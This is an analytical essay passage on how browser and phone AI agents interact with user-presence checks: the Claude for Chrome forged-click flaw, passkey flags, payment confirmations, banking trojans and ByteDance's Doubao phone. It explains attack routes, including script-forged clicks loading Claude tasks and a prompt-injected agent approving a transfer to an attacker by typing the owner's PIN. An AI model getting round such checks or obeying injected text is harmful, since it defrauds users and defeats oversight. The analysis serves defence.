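In late April 2026 the security firm LayerX found a flaw that became known as ClaudeBleed. Claude for Chrome accepted instructions from any code running on the claude.ai website, including code injected by another extension. In May Anthropic restricted outside callers to nine preset tasks. Three are practice exercises for new users, three operate the DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow websites, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

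Manifold Security, another firm, then looked at how those tasks start. The Hacker News described its findings in July 2026, and TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* (2026) names Ax Sharma as the researcher. Claude for Chrome listens for a click on a particular button on claude.ai, reads which task the button stands for, and opens a side panel with the matching prompt already loaded. It does not check isTrusted, so a script's click works as well as a person's. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* summarises the researchers' point that Anthropic's restriction had limited what a caller could ask for but not who could ask.

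The attack works only if the owner has installed a second extension with permission to run scripts on claude.ai, so an ordinary hostile website can't carry it out. Browser control must also be on in Claude for Chrome, as it is by default once the owner has finished the introduction.

In the default mode, "ask before acting", the forged click loads the task, but the owner has to click an approval box before Claude reads anything. Manifold scored the flaw in this mode at 7.7 out of 10 (high) on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. If the owner has chosen "Act without asking", the task runs with no prompt, and the score rises to 9.6 (critical). The approval box is also a presence check, and a better one than the click, since a person at least has to respond to it. But it looks like any other request from Claude, so someone who uses the extension daily could easily approve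 it without wondering who had asked. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people do not reliably notice or act on warnings.

Manifold reported a second flaw: the side panel's address can contain a setting that skips all permission checks. A panel opened with that setting starts work immediately and shows a red warning only after the session has begun. Outsiders can't exploit this flaw by itself, because only the extension can currently build such an address. If a later flaw let an outsider build one, the forged click would no longer trigger an approval box, even for users who had never chosen the riskier mode.

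Anthropic received both reports on 21 May, acknowledged them the next day and then closed them. It said it was already tracking the forged click under the ClaudeBleed report, which was awaiting a complete fix. On the second flaw, it argued that the extension uses the setting only for tasks that the owner has told it to run unattended. The ClaudeBleed report was marked as resolved before 9 June, but Manifold found on 7 July that version 1.0.80 had the same code for both flaws as version 1.0.72. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80 and confirmed this. As of 14 July, Anthropic had not released a patch or publicly responded to the findings.

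Manifold proposes a one-line fix that ignores any click whose isTrusted value is false. The check would be reliable because it would run in the extension, not in the page, and it would stop the attack Manifold demonstrated.

Checking isTrusted would not stop a click from browser automation, which arrives with isTrusted set to true. If a user had a second agent that controlled the whole browser, and a hostile page persuaded it to press the button on claude.ai that loads a task, Claude for Chrome would receive a trusted click and load the task. A rogue extension could also place the button under something the user meant to press, so that the user's own click loaded the task. In both cases, Claude for Chrome would need some other way to confirm that the user wanted the task.

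### Whether an agent's click is the user's

One could object that this treats the agent as separate from Mara's browser, when it is part of it. Browsers already act for people by filling in addresses and following redirects without a user action each time, and nobody says that this deceives the page. On this view, the agent's click is Mara's click because she sent the agent, and the browser is right to grant user activation.

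This view has some support from a W3C group that reviews the architecture of the web. The group's draft *Web User Agents* (2026) defines a user agent as software that interacts with websites on behalf of its user, including by performing actions that the user has "requested or authorized". It counts generative AI systems that take automated actions for a person as user agents. W3C has not endorsed the draft, but the definition is a natural extension of how the standards have long used the term.

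I think few would dispute that an honest agent's input should count as user activation. The activation rule exists to restrain pages, and a page that opens a bill because the user's agent asked for it isn't imposing on anyone. Refusing activation to agents would also break features their owners want, such as the browser's payment window, and could lock out people who use assistive software.

But the argument covers fewer cases than it seems to. If a hijacked agent clicks a button on Mara's bank's website, she did not request or authorise that click, so under the draft's definition it is not an action on her behalf. The browser cannot distinguish it from the agent's other clicks. An ordinary browser could treat all of its input as the user's because the text of a web page could not cause it to press a button.

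The draft also gives user agents duties of protection, honesty and loyalty to the person they serve. They must help people avoid deception and make it clear when a page seeks greater access. If a page asks for several permissions together, user activation must come first, and the person must know everything they are granting. When a human clicks, they notice much of this themselves. If an agent's click is to count as Mara's, the agent or the browser around it has to notice these things for her and tell her what it did. The draft requires user agents to communicate automatic actions clearly to the user, but doesn't require them to tell the website.

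W3C members discussed the security of agentic browsing at their 2025 conference, in a session that Chris Fredrickson and Johann Hofmann proposed. The session's description, W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), includes the question of how "prompt injected user agents" affect the web's security model, and lists the goal as brainstorming and sharing knowledge.

Neither of these W3C documents proposes a mark that would tell a page that an agent had clicked. With such a mark, a bank could accept an agent's click for an €84.20 bill but require a person for a larger sum. A shop could also use it to turn all agents away, which fits poorly with the idea that people may choose their own user agent and would give agent makers a reason to leave the mark off. Roesner and Kohlbrenner instead ask browsers to reserve certain sensitive actions for real users, for instance through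 a secure interface that the agent cannot operate.

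## The user-presence and user-verification flags in passkey sign-in

In a passkey sign-in, the presence check happens outside the web page. The browser, the operating system or the authenticator shows the prompt, the authenticator collects the gesture, and the website's server receives a signed report. Two bits of that report concern the person. The UP flag ("user present") means an interaction took place, and the UV flag ("user verified") means the authenticator accepted a PIN, password or biometric. If Mara's agent signs in to her electricity company for her, how reliable the flags are as evidence about her depends on which device or program set them.

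### What the authenticator signs

Under W3C's WebAuthn standard, a sign-in goes like this:

1. The company's server generates a random challenge of at least 16 bytes, keeps a copy, and sends it to the page with the company's domain and a setting for user verification.
2. A script on the page passes these to the browser and asks for a sign-in.
3. The browser writes the client data, which includes the type of operation, the challenge and the origin (the address of the site that asked). It sends the authenticator the domain and a hash of the client data, which is a fixed-length digest that changes if the data changes.
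4. The authenticator finds a passkey for that domain and collects a gesture from the user.
5. It builds the authenticator data: a hash of the domain (32 bytes), the flags (1 byte) and a counter (4 bytes).
6. It signs the authenticator data and the client data hash together with the passkey's private key.
7. The server checks the result.

Without optional extras, the message signed during passkey sign-in is 69 bytes (552 bits) long. Two of those bits, the user-presence and user-verification flags, describe the person signing in.

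The server checks that the challenge is the one it issued, which stops anyone from replaying an old sign-in. It compares the origin and the domain hash with its own, which defeats phishing sites because the browser fills in the origin and the page cannot change it. It then checks the flags and verifies the signature with the public key it stored when Mara registered. If anything altered the flags in transit, the signature no longer matches. Finally, it checks the counter, since a value that has not risen may mean someone has copied the passkey.

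An agent that signs in on the company's real site with Mara's real passkey passes the challenge, origin and signature checks just as she would. The client data has no field for how input was produced, so the isTrusted mark and the operating system's marks on injected input never reach the server. The server has only the user-presence and user-verification flags to indicate whether a person took part.

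### Reading the flags byte

Programmers usually write the byte in hexadecimal, or base 16, with the prefix 0x. Each of its eight bits has its own meaning:

| Bit | Adds | Meaning when set | 0x01 | 0x05 | 0x1D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | User present (UP) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | Reserved | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | User verified (UV) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | Passkey may be backed up | 0 | 0 | 1 |
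| 4 | 16 | Passkey is backed up now | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | Reserved | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 64 | New public key included (registration) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 128 | Extension data included | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A touch on a simple security key gives 0x01. A sign-in that also involved a PIN or fingerprint gives 0x05 (4 + 1). The last column shows the value a server would expect from a passkey that syncs between someone's devices, which is 16 + 8 + 4 + 1 = 29, or 0x1D.

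A server that follows the standard rejects any sign-in without the UP bit. If the electricity company set user verification to "required", 0x01 fails and 0x05 passes. If it left the default, "preferred", the server ignores the UV bit and both pass, so the company doesn't require Mara's fingerprint even if she gives it every time.

W3C also says that servers must not count UV as an authentication factor the first time a passkey reports it, because they have no basis yet for trusting the authenticator's verification. They should ask for another factor of similar strength before relying on UV.

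The flags can also indicate that nobody did anything. In *Handling UP=false/UV=false from Apple's Automatic Passkey Upgrade during credential creation*, a developer describes passkeys that Apple's software creates in the background after a password sign-in, with both flags set to 0. The developer thought this conflicted with the W3C standard. The standard's current text does allow registration without a gesture if the user has already agreed to have a passkey created, but it has no such exception for sign-in.

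The standard describes a sign-in signature as the authenticator's assertion that the user "has consented to a specific transaction", such as logging in, but the two flags support less than that. W3C's definition of consent includes understanding the prompt, and none of the eight bits represents consent in that sense. Gervais points out that the UV flag also does not identify which local factor the user presented, so a server cannot tell a fingerprint from a PIN.

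### Five authenticators that can send the same byte

According to W3C, the authenticator controls this data, and trust in the data depends on the relying party's assessment of the authenticator. At one extreme, the authenticator is part of the browser, and its report "may be no more trustworthy than the client data". At the other, it is a separate device with its own secure hardware. The relying party receives the data in the same format in both cases.

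A USB security key with a touch sensor is close to the second extreme. The sensor is part of the key, so a command from the computer cannot replace a touch. Many of these keys can also require a PIN, which the owner types on the computer's keyboard. User verification is supposed to be a stronger test than user presence, but it is easier to pass for an agent that knows the PIN, because the agent can type the PIN but cannot touch the key.

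The fingerprint or face reader in a laptop or phone also needs a finger or face, which software doesn't have. But most of these devices accept a PIN or password when the reader fails, and an agent can try to enter one. The resulting flags would be the same as those from a fingerprint or face check.

A correct PIN shows that whoever or whatever typed it knew the PIN. Mara's agent can get through only if the operating system accepts synthesized keystrokes in the PIN dialog and the agent knows the PIN. Guessing is unlikely to work where the authenticator limits failed attempts, as W3C allows. But people do share such secrets with agents. *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Biometric Update's report from the FIDO Alliance's 2026 conference, mentions that NIST has seen people oversharing their credentials with their agents.

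A password manager can also act as an authenticator. If it is already unlocked and requires only a click on "Continue", a synthesized click can meet that requirement, and the manager then sends the UP bit as 1.

The last kind is the virtual authenticator, which W3C defines so that developers can automate tests of their sign-in pages. A test program creates one through WebDriver. One setting controls whether the simulated user consents, and by default they always do. Another makes every user verification succeed or every one fail. A virtual authenticator can therefore produce 0x01 as soon as it is created, and 0x05 after a configuration change, with no person present.

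It can do this only for passkeys that were created in it or loaded into it with their private keys. Mara's passkey stays in her laptop's secure hardware, so an agent would first have to register a new passkey on her account, which requires being signed in already.

The table shows whether an agent could get each authenticator to report that a user is present or verified. A dagger marks an entry inferred from the input routes described earlier, and a particular product may behave differently.

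| Authenticator | Agent inside one page | Browser-wide agent | Device-wide agent | Cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security key with touch sensor | No. It can request a sign-in but not touch the key | No, for the same reason | No, even if it can type the key's PIN | No. The key is not attached to the server |
| Built-in fingerprint or face reader | No. The prompt is outside the page | No, if the operating system shows the prompt† | Not by fingerprint; perhaps through the PIN option† | No. Mara's reader is elsewhere |
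| Built-in authenticator, PIN typed into a dialog | No. The prompt is outside the page | No, if the operating system shows the prompt† | Yes, if it knows the PIN and the dialog accepts synthesized keystrokes† | No. Mara's device is elsewhere |
| Password manager that asks for a click | No, if the prompt is outside the page† | Yes, if the prompt appears inside the browser† | Yes, unless the manager filters synthesized clicks† | Yes, if the manager and its passkeys are on the server† |
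| Virtual authenticator | No. Page scripts cannot give the commands | Yes, if its tools include those commands | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |

Notte's *What are passkeys for AI agents*, a vendor's glossary entry, gives the main reason for the cloud column: an agent in a fresh cloud browser has no stable device to which the user's passkey is bound. Mara's phone can sign in a nearby computer through what W3C calls the hybrid transport, but it can't sign in the cloud browser, because that method includes a proximity check and the browser runs in a data centre.

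W3C warns designers to be cautious about giving up proximity. If an attacker can invoke an authenticator from a distance, they can trick its owner into approving a request that started elsewhere, even if the authenticator tests for user presence.

### What attestation adds

A relying party can try to find out which row of the table applies. When Mara registers a passkey, her authenticator may supply an attestation, a signed statement about what made the passkey. In the most common form, the manufacturer gives every authenticator of one model or batch the same attestation key. The server verifies the signature and looks up the model, for example in the FIDO Alliance's metadata service, to learn how that model protects its keys.

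Without attestation, an authenticator can still name its model, but W3C says that name is not provably authentic. An authenticator can also sign its attestation with the new passkey, but that does not prove where the authenticator came from. With this kind of attestation, or with none, the authenticator "provides no guarantees about its operation to the Relying Party", according to the standard. An electricity company that accepts any passkey cannot tell whether 0x05 came from Mara's finger or from a test tool.

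A sound attestation still leaves gaps that matter with agents:

- It describes the authenticator that created the passkey. A synced passkey can move to another one, which the statement doesn't cover. The backup bits reveal this possibility, so a strict server could refuse passkeys that have bit 3 set.
- It may identify a model of laptop with a good fingerprint reader, but not whether the owner used the reader or typed a PIN on a given morning.
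- On Android, one attestation format comes from a secure environment, while the authenticator data, including the flags, comes from outside it. W3C expects the server to check that the two are consistent.

Attestation is also open to a substitution attack. Hostile code running in the company's page while Mara registers can replace her new passkey with the attacker's. W3C notes that requiring a manufacturer's attestation makes this harder, since the attacker might need a genuine authenticator of the same model, but doesn't rule it out.

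A bank that issues security keys to its own staff can easily require a known model. If an electricity company with a few million customers did the same, it would turn away everyone whose password manager or phone doesn't provide attestation, to guard against a fraud it may never have seen.

### The dispute over whether agents can use passkeys

Several people who write about passkeys say that agents can't use them. In *AI Agents Authentication*, Delitz (2025) answers the question with "an unequivocal and resounding no". The newsletter issue *Claude Code, OpenClaw, ChatGPT Agent & Passkeys* lists a fingerprint, Face ID and a PIN as physical gestures and says that "No software agent can fake that". Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, a proposal for giving agents their own credentials, assumes that an autonomous process cannot operate a passkey.

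In September 2026, Transmit Security, which sells identity and fraud-prevention software to banks, announced a webinar titled *How AI Agents Operate Passkeys With No Human in the Loop*, promising a live demonstration. The company asked what evidence of user presence or verification "actually" proves once agents work directly in banking applications, and warned that a successful sign-in may no longer show a bank whether a human is operating the session.

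Delitz writes for a passkey company, and Biometric Update's *Transmit Security taps Matt Thompson as CEO* describes Transmit Security's new product for detecting and controlling AI agents. Both sides have a commercial interest, so it is better to rely on how the mechanisms work than on either side's claims.

The claim about passkeys that software alone cannot supply the gesture is correct for the touch-sensor key. A motor could press the sensor, but Mara would have to build it. The claim about fingerprints is also correct, provided that the device has no PIN option the agent can use, a condition the claim omits.

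Delitz's claim about PINs is too broad. He says an agent cannot "programmatically enter a PIN into an OS-level security prompt" because agents typically run on a server, away from the prompt. But Mara's agent runs on her laptop, so whether it can type into the prompt depends on the operating system's filters and on whether it knows the PIN. WebAuthn doesn't guarantee that the filters will block the agent or that the agent won't know the PIN.

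The claim is wrong for a password manager that asks for a click. Delitz's own definitions give "clicking 'OK' on a prompt" as an example of user presence, and agents routinely produce clicks.

Delitz also argues that letting an agent use a passkey without the gesture would destroy the security model. He says the private key is tied to a physical device and its use to a physical person's action, which together prove that this user consented just now. That is a good reason for authenticator makers to keep agents out, but it isn't evidence that they have, since the standard allows software authenticators and synced passkeys, which aren't tied to one device.

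*Pass the Passkey*, by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows that malware already running on a computer could authenticate with Google's synced passkeys without user interaction and bypass user verification. The finding concerns one vendor's system and a compromised machine, but a hijacked agent with control of the whole device may be in much the same position as the malware.

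Transmit Security's title describes the lower rows of the table fairly well and the top row badly. A bank can learn little about other authenticators from a demonstration with one. Transmit Security's more modest question is harder to dismiss, because a bank that accepts any passkey receives the same bits from all five kinds. The FIDO Alliance appears to agree that something is missing, since its planned work includes a way for services to verify cryptographically that an agent is acting for an authenticated user.

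### Authentication intent

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover people signing in to government systems, use a different concept called authentication intent, the deliberate sign-in step described in the first section. A face scan alone doesn't meet this requirement, but a face scan plus a button tap does.

The rule treats the face match and the button press as separate evidence, so an agent can supply the press while the user supplies only the face. Suppose Mara sits down at the laptop to read a letter while her agent starts a passkey sign-in on the company's site. The camera recognises her, and the agent clicks the on-screen confirm button. If the operating system accepts synthesized clicks there, the server receives 0x05, which means both flags are set. The authenticator has accurately reported a recognised face and a button press, but Mara was reading her letter and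 did not confirm the sign-in.

A physical button would prevent this, and so would an operating system that blocks synthesized clicks on that prompt. The face scan does not prevent it. The touch-sensor key has the opposite weakness, because somebody made a deliberate gesture but it could have been Mara's son.

### After the sign-in

Mara could make all of this irrelevant by signing in herself. If she touches an attested security key and enters her PIN at nine o'clock, the company's server checks the signature and finds 0x05. It then follows W3C's example of the next step by returning a success page and setting an authentication cookie, which her browser will attach to every later request. Mara leaves, and when the agent presses Pay at five past nine, the payment request includes the cookie. Anyone at the company who looks into it will find a valid sign-in by a person five minutes before the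 agent's payment.

No flag covers that payment, because WebAuthn reports on one sign-in at a time. An agent that cannot touch the key can wait until its owner has done so. Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 Ships Hardware-Backed Authorization for AI Agent Workflows* says that any agent with the user's permissions can then take "hundreds of consequential actions without further cryptographic proof of intent". The article presents this problem alongside a product meant to solve it, a security key with a new signing feature intended to prove a person's approval of each action. Still, its description of sessions is accurate for any site that asks for a passkey only at sign-in.

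Some products build in this division of labour. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* describes 1Password's password manager for Anthropic's Claude. When Claude reaches a login page, 1Password shows the user which credential Claude is requesting and why. After the user approves with a biometric, 1Password fills in the password or one-time code without revealing it to the model, and withdraws access when the task is finished. This protects the password well, but the biometric check is between the user and 1Password. The website receives an ordinary password login followed by a series of requests, with no UP or UV flag.

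An ordinary session also does not distinguish between tasks. Biometric Update's article on Transmit Security gives the example of a customer who authorises an assistant to buy an airline ticket but not to transfer money or change account credentials. If the assistant works in the customer's own session, that limit exists only in her instructions. At the FIDO conference, Dominic Forrest of the biometrics company iProov raised the same concern about agents that hold a valid passkey sign-in when nobody has verified the specific intent behind it.

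The usual remedy is a step-up, in which the site asks for a fresh passkey gesture before anything sensitive. Delitz recommends one for transferring funds. With a touch-sensor key, this helps by bringing Mara back to the laptop. But the 69 bytes that her key signs contain no amount or payee. The server generated the challenge, so it can record that it belongs to a payment of €84.20, but Mara's prompt may show only her account and the site that is asking. If her agent has been hijacked and has started a different payment at the same company, her touch will approve it, unless the site uses one of the payment versions of passkeys that display the amount.

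More frequent step-ups might not help. At the same conference, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, warned of consent exhaustion. Someone who has already touched her security key twelve times in one morning for her agent is unlikely to read the next prompt carefully.

Ganesan's design, which he has not yet fully built, replaces UP and UV with two other flags. One means the agent is acting within limits a person signed earlier. The other means a person approved this particular action, and it counts only if the message also carries that person's passkey signature over a hash of the action's details. A company could then distinguish a payment Mara approved from one her agent made on standing instructions. But her approval is also a WebAuthn signature with a UP bit, so if her passkey manager accepts the agent's clicks, the agent can approve its own request.

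## Tap-to-confirm payments

A passkey sign-in doesn't cover the payments that follow it, so payment systems ask for a separate confirmation. The common kinds differ mostly in which details they bind, such as the amount or the payee. A confirmation binds a detail if changing that detail later invalidates the confirmation.

Pressing the Buy button in a shop that has the customer's card on file doesn't prove who pressed it or what they agreed to pay. The press sends the shop a request with the cookie from an earlier sign-in, and the shop charges the card for whatever is in the basket on its server. Banking and wallet apps check a little more. Some ask for a fingerprint when they open and then accept a plain tap for each payment, so the tap has to come from a phone that somebody has unlocked. But the fingerprint comes before the payment, so it can't be tied to the payment's details.

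With a bank approval, the bank sends a prompt showing the amount and payee, and the approval is valid only for that amount and payee. With a signed confirmation, the customer's key signs the details that the browser displayed, so the bank also gets evidence of what was on the screen.

| Confirmation | What it binds | Where the details appear | What an agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-card Buy button | Nothing beyond a signed-in session | The shop's page | A click in the page |
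| In-app button after unlock | An unlocked phone and an open app | The app's screen | A tap, once somebody has unlocked the app |
| Bank approval | Amount and payee | The bank's prompt | Access to the prompt and to the factors it asks for |
| Signed confirmation | Amount, payee, card and the address of the shop's page | A browser dialog | Access to the dialog, and a way through user verification |

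Some phone wallets also require a double press of a physical button. This adds evidence that a person is physically present, but it doesn't change what the confirmation binds.

### A code for one amount and one payee

EU law requires the third kind for many online payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the technical rules for strong customer authentication, a check that uses at least two of three things: something the customer knows, something they have, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The check has to produce an authentication code that nobody can forge and that the bank accepts only once. For remote payments, Article 5 adds a rule known as dynamic linking, with four parts:

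1. The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to when starting the payment.
3. The code that the bank accepts corresponds to that original amount and payee.
4. Any change to either one invalidates the code.

The regulation doesn't specify how to compute the code. For example, a bank could compute it as C = f(K, N, A, P), where K is a secret key, N a number used once, A the amount and P the payee's account. If the account changes to P′ after the payer approves, the bank computes f(K, N, A, P′), gets a different result from C, and refuses the payment. The European Banking Authority, which answers questions about the rules, says the code does not have to be computed on the payer's device. A bank may therefore do the whole calculation on its own servers, with the phone or laptop sending little more than the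 payer's approval.

For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the list of payees, but the wording doesn't mention the individual sums. If Mara approved six bills at once, moving €50 from one listed payee to another would change neither the total nor the list.

Banks may also skip the check in certain cases, some of which matter for agents. One exemption covers remote payments of up to €30, provided that earlier such payments since the last full check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Read literally, the second condition allows six payments of €30, or €180 in total, before the bank has to check again. Another exemption covers payments that the bank's own risk analysis rates as low-risk, if they are below a set amount and show no warning signs such as unusual spending or an unfamiliar device. Mara's €84.20 payment might well qualify.

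The exemption for trusted payees works better when an agent makes the payments. If Mara has put her electricity company on her bank's list of trusted payees, the bank may let the agent pay it without asking her. The exemption doesn't cover payments to accounts that aren't on the list, or adding an account to it. The prompt then appears mainly when something has changed, which is when she would want to see it.

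### A signature over what the browser displayed

W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft standard for browsers, adapts passkeys to payments. Banks can already put payment details into the challenge of an ordinary sign-in, but W3C calls that a misuse of the challenge. The draft does it this way:

1. The shop tells the customer's bank about the payment. The bank replies with a random challenge and the identifiers of the customer's passkeys.
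2. A script on the shop's page gives these to the browser, along with the total, the payee's name or web address, and a description of the card.
3. The browser opens its own dialog with the payment details and asks whether to go ahead.
4. If the answer is yes, the browser starts a passkey check and insists on user verification.
5. The browser writes the payment details into the client data, and the authenticator signs a hash of it, as in any passkey sign-in.
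6. The shop forwards the result to the bank.

The payment details reach the authenticator only through the hash, so the signed message need not grow beyond 69 bytes. Changing one digit of the amount still invalidates the signature.

The bank then checks more than it would for a sign-in. It checks that the client data is of the payment type, and that the payee, total, card and address of the requesting page match what it expected the customer to see. W3C gives the example of a shop that tells the bank about a $100 purchase but passes $1 to the browser. The customer approves $1 and the signature covers that amount, so the bank can see the mismatch. In most online payments today, the bank has to trust that the shop displayed the right amount.

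The draft also provides for a second signature from a key that the browser keeps on one device. W3C added it because synced passkeys may not meet rules that require possession of a particular device. The second signature does not stop Mara's agent, because the agent uses her browser on her laptop.

W3C's *Call for Implementations* links the feature to the EU rules and to "cryptographic evidence of user consent". A 2023 W3C announcement quotes Entersekt, a payments company, as saying that the card industry's protocol for checking online payments already supports it. But W3C promises only that the browser will present the details in a way that a hostile website, or a hostile script on a good one, can't get around. That promise doesn't cover an agent that operates the browser or the whole laptop.

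Some of the draft's details make it easier for an agent to confirm a payment. The browser may open the dialog without user activation, for instance after a redirect from another site. W3C suggests ignoring clicks just after the dialog appears, so that a page can't trick someone into clicking on it, but an agent can wait before clicking. A program can also use WebDriver to switch on a test mode in which the browser acts "as if the user has seen the transaction details and accepted them". The signed fields don't record that the browser was in this mode.

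The passkey check still follows, and it is the harder part. The draft points the browser to authenticators built into the device, which excludes separate security keys with touch sensors and leaves only the built-in readers and their PIN fallback.

### The bill with a changed payee

Suppose hidden text in an email hijacks Mara's agent by claiming that the electricity company has a new bank account. The agent opens her bank's site and orders a transfer of €84.20 to the attacker.

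The bank treats the attacker's account as the payee because it has received no other. It sends a prompt showing €84.20 and the name on that account. Somebody approves, and the bank checks the returned code against the order, finds that they match, and pays. Article 5 refers to the payee "agreed to by the payer when initiating the transaction". Mara agreed to pay her electricity company, but she said so to her agent, and the bank never received that instruction.

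Suppose the hidden text sends the agent to a hostile payment site that uses Secure Payment Confirmation, and the site asks Mara's bank for €84.20 under its own name. The browser's dialog shows that name and amount, the authenticator signs them, and the bank finds that they match the order. If the site put the electricity company's name in the dialog instead, the bank would notice that the signed name differed from the one in the order.

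So the step that catches the change depends on when it happens:

| What changes | Bank approval with a linked code | Secure Payment Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts the payment with the wrong payee | Only a person who reads the prompt | Only a person who reads the dialog |
| The shop displays one payee and gives the bank another | A person who reads the bank's prompt | The bank, when it compares the signed payee with the order |
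| Something alters the payee after the approval | The bank, because the code no longer fits | The bank, because the signature no longer fits |

A hijacked agent doesn't need to wait for the third row, because it starts the payment and can enter the wrong payee from the beginning. Stopping the payment then depends on a person reading the payee's name. Mara would have a fair chance of noticing the wrong name if the prompt appeared on a phone in her hand, but a worse one if the attacker had picked a name similar to her supplier's.

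If the agent also answers the confirmation prompt, no person reads the payee's name. For the bank approval, the agent needs the factors that the bank asks for, and in Mara's case both are on the laptop. For Secure Payment Confirmation, it has to accept the dialog and pass user verification, for example by typing a PIN that she once gave it. The resulting code or signature is genuine and covers the right fields, so every comparison at the bank succeeds. The cryptography ensures that the payment shown on the screen matches the one the bank receives, but it doesn't stop a hijacked agent from approving that payment.

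Even if the confirmation succeeds, the bank's fraud checks might still stop the payment. The EU regulation requires banks to monitor transactions for signs of fraud, including malware and known fraud scenarios. A first transfer to an unfamiliar account could trigger an alert, but I wouldn't rely on that for a payment of €84.20.

### Malware that pays from the victim's own phone

Criminals learned years ago that software can operate a banking app by pressing its buttons. *The Rage of Android Banking Trojans* (2021), by ThreatFabric, a company that tracks mobile malware, describes how thieves adopted this method. Until about 2020, they mostly stole a victim's login with a fake screen over the real app, then used it on another device. Newer trojans make the transfer on the victim's own phone.

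Banking trojans can operate a phone through Android's accessibility service, which exists to help people with disabilities. An app with this permission can read anything the owner can see and take any action the owner can. The attack requires that the trojan is on the phone and that the owner has switched on the permission, usually after a string of misleading messages. A trojan called Gustuff could then open the victim's banking app, log in, and send money to an accomplice's account. Trojans could also record what authenticator apps displayed, which let them get past many one-time code checks.

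Medusa, another trojan, could replace the account number in a payment form while the victim was filling it in. This is the case in the first row of the table above, with a person pressing the confirm button. Dynamic linking doesn't help because the bank receives the payee's details only after the swap, and only a victim who rereads the account number will notice the change.

ThreatFabric counted 757 stolen logins from one Gustuff botnet in a single week, and automated transfer attempts in countries such as the UK, Canada and Australia. ThreatFabric doesn't say how many attempts succeeded. The method is still in use. American Banker's *New Android banking trojan RatOn threatens U.S. banks* describes a newer trojan with automated transfers, aimed at a single Czech bank.

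Banks in Singapore responded by checking the phone for risky apps instead of checking the tap. From 5 August 2023, one of them, OCBC, stopped its Android app from opening if the phone had another app that came from outside the official stores and had the accessibility permission on. This also kept thieves out of the bank's website, because customers without a separate hardware token needed the app to log in there. OCBC (2023) says that in the first month the feature protected more than 30 customers with over S$2 million in savings, and that nobody using the new version reported a loss to malware. The S$2 million is what the accounts held, not what thieves tried to take, and a month is a short period. Still, scammers already controlled these phones, and the money was not taken.

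Other banks followed within weeks. Mothership's *DBS & UOB to restrict access to digital services* (2023) reports that UOB began blocking phones with sideloaded apps that had risky permissions, and that DBS added screen-sharing to its reasons for restricting access. These checks also affected people with nothing wrong with their phones. The MileLion, a personal blog, complained that HSBC's version flagged any app with the accessibility permission, ruling out some password managers and also screen readers such as TalkBack, which blind customers depend on.

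OCBC's rule works poorly for AI agents. An agent from an official store meets only one of the rule's two conditions, so the bank's app opens as usual. An agent that the phone's manufacturer builds into the system may meet neither. HSBC's stricter rule would catch agents from official stores, along with screen readers, but would probably miss built-in agents.

### The Doubao phone

An agent of the second kind went on sale in December 2025, when ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, put a preview of its Doubao assistant on the Nubia M153, a phone made by ZTE. The assistant read the screen and simulated taps. HK01's *豆包AI手機遭微信阿里限制* reports that a user could ask for the best price on a product, and the assistant would search several shopping apps, collect coupons and place the order. It then asked the user to complete the payment by hand.

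Despite that restraint, Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* reports that, within three days of the launch, users were logged out of the messaging app WeChat with a message about an abnormal login environment. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank prompted users to switch the assistant off before continuing. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) reports that the shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay were also among the apps that barred or restricted the phone's users. Tencent, which owns WeChat, denied targeting the phone and suggested that existing security controls might have reacted to it. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) gives a similar explanation, that simulated taps set off the controls.

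ByteDance disabled the assistant in financial services, apps that pay out rewards and competitive games, according to Digital Watch's *Growing app restrictions hit ByteDance’s AI smartphone rollout*. TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025) reports that Chinese media claimed regulators had summoned the company's executives, and that an unnamed source denied this to reporters.

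The consumer version arrived in September 2026 on a second phone, the NaviX Ultra, with rules on which apps the assistant could operate. Under ByteDance's Screen Automation Execution Protocol, a developer can forbid the assistant from operating an app, or only certain pages or actions. The contentious part is the treatment of apps whose developers don't respond. 萬 explains in *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入* that the assistant could not operate these apps for the first 30 days, after which ByteDance would open them to it in stages, according to risk.

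Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026) counted 151 apps that had refused Doubao by mid-October, and other reports gave 155. They included WeChat, Alipay, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and China Merchants Bank. Security can't explain every refusal, since the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi refused too. 萬 points out that Tencent and Alibaba account for 57.4% of the list, and that a shopping platform loses advertising income if an agent does the browsing. Banks have less advertising income to lose and more reason to worry about accounts.

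Lianhe Zaobao's *豆包手機助手主動限制AI對金融類應用的操作能力* reports that a week later ByteDance restricted its own assistant's use of financial apps, including banking, payment and credit apps. By then the refusals totaled 166.

In November China's industry ministry published an explanation of a new notice on phones, tablets and wearables with preinstalled agents. According to Yesky's *工信部為智能體終端立規*, these devices need a fraud-risk assessment before they go on the market, and their agents should carry a unique identity code. App stores should have developers declare, with an electronic signature, whether they accept agents operating their apps, and an agent may not force access to an app whose developer hasn't agreed. This appears to reverse ByteDance's default, which eventually treated developers who didn't respond as having given permission.

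### Orders that agents place in 2026

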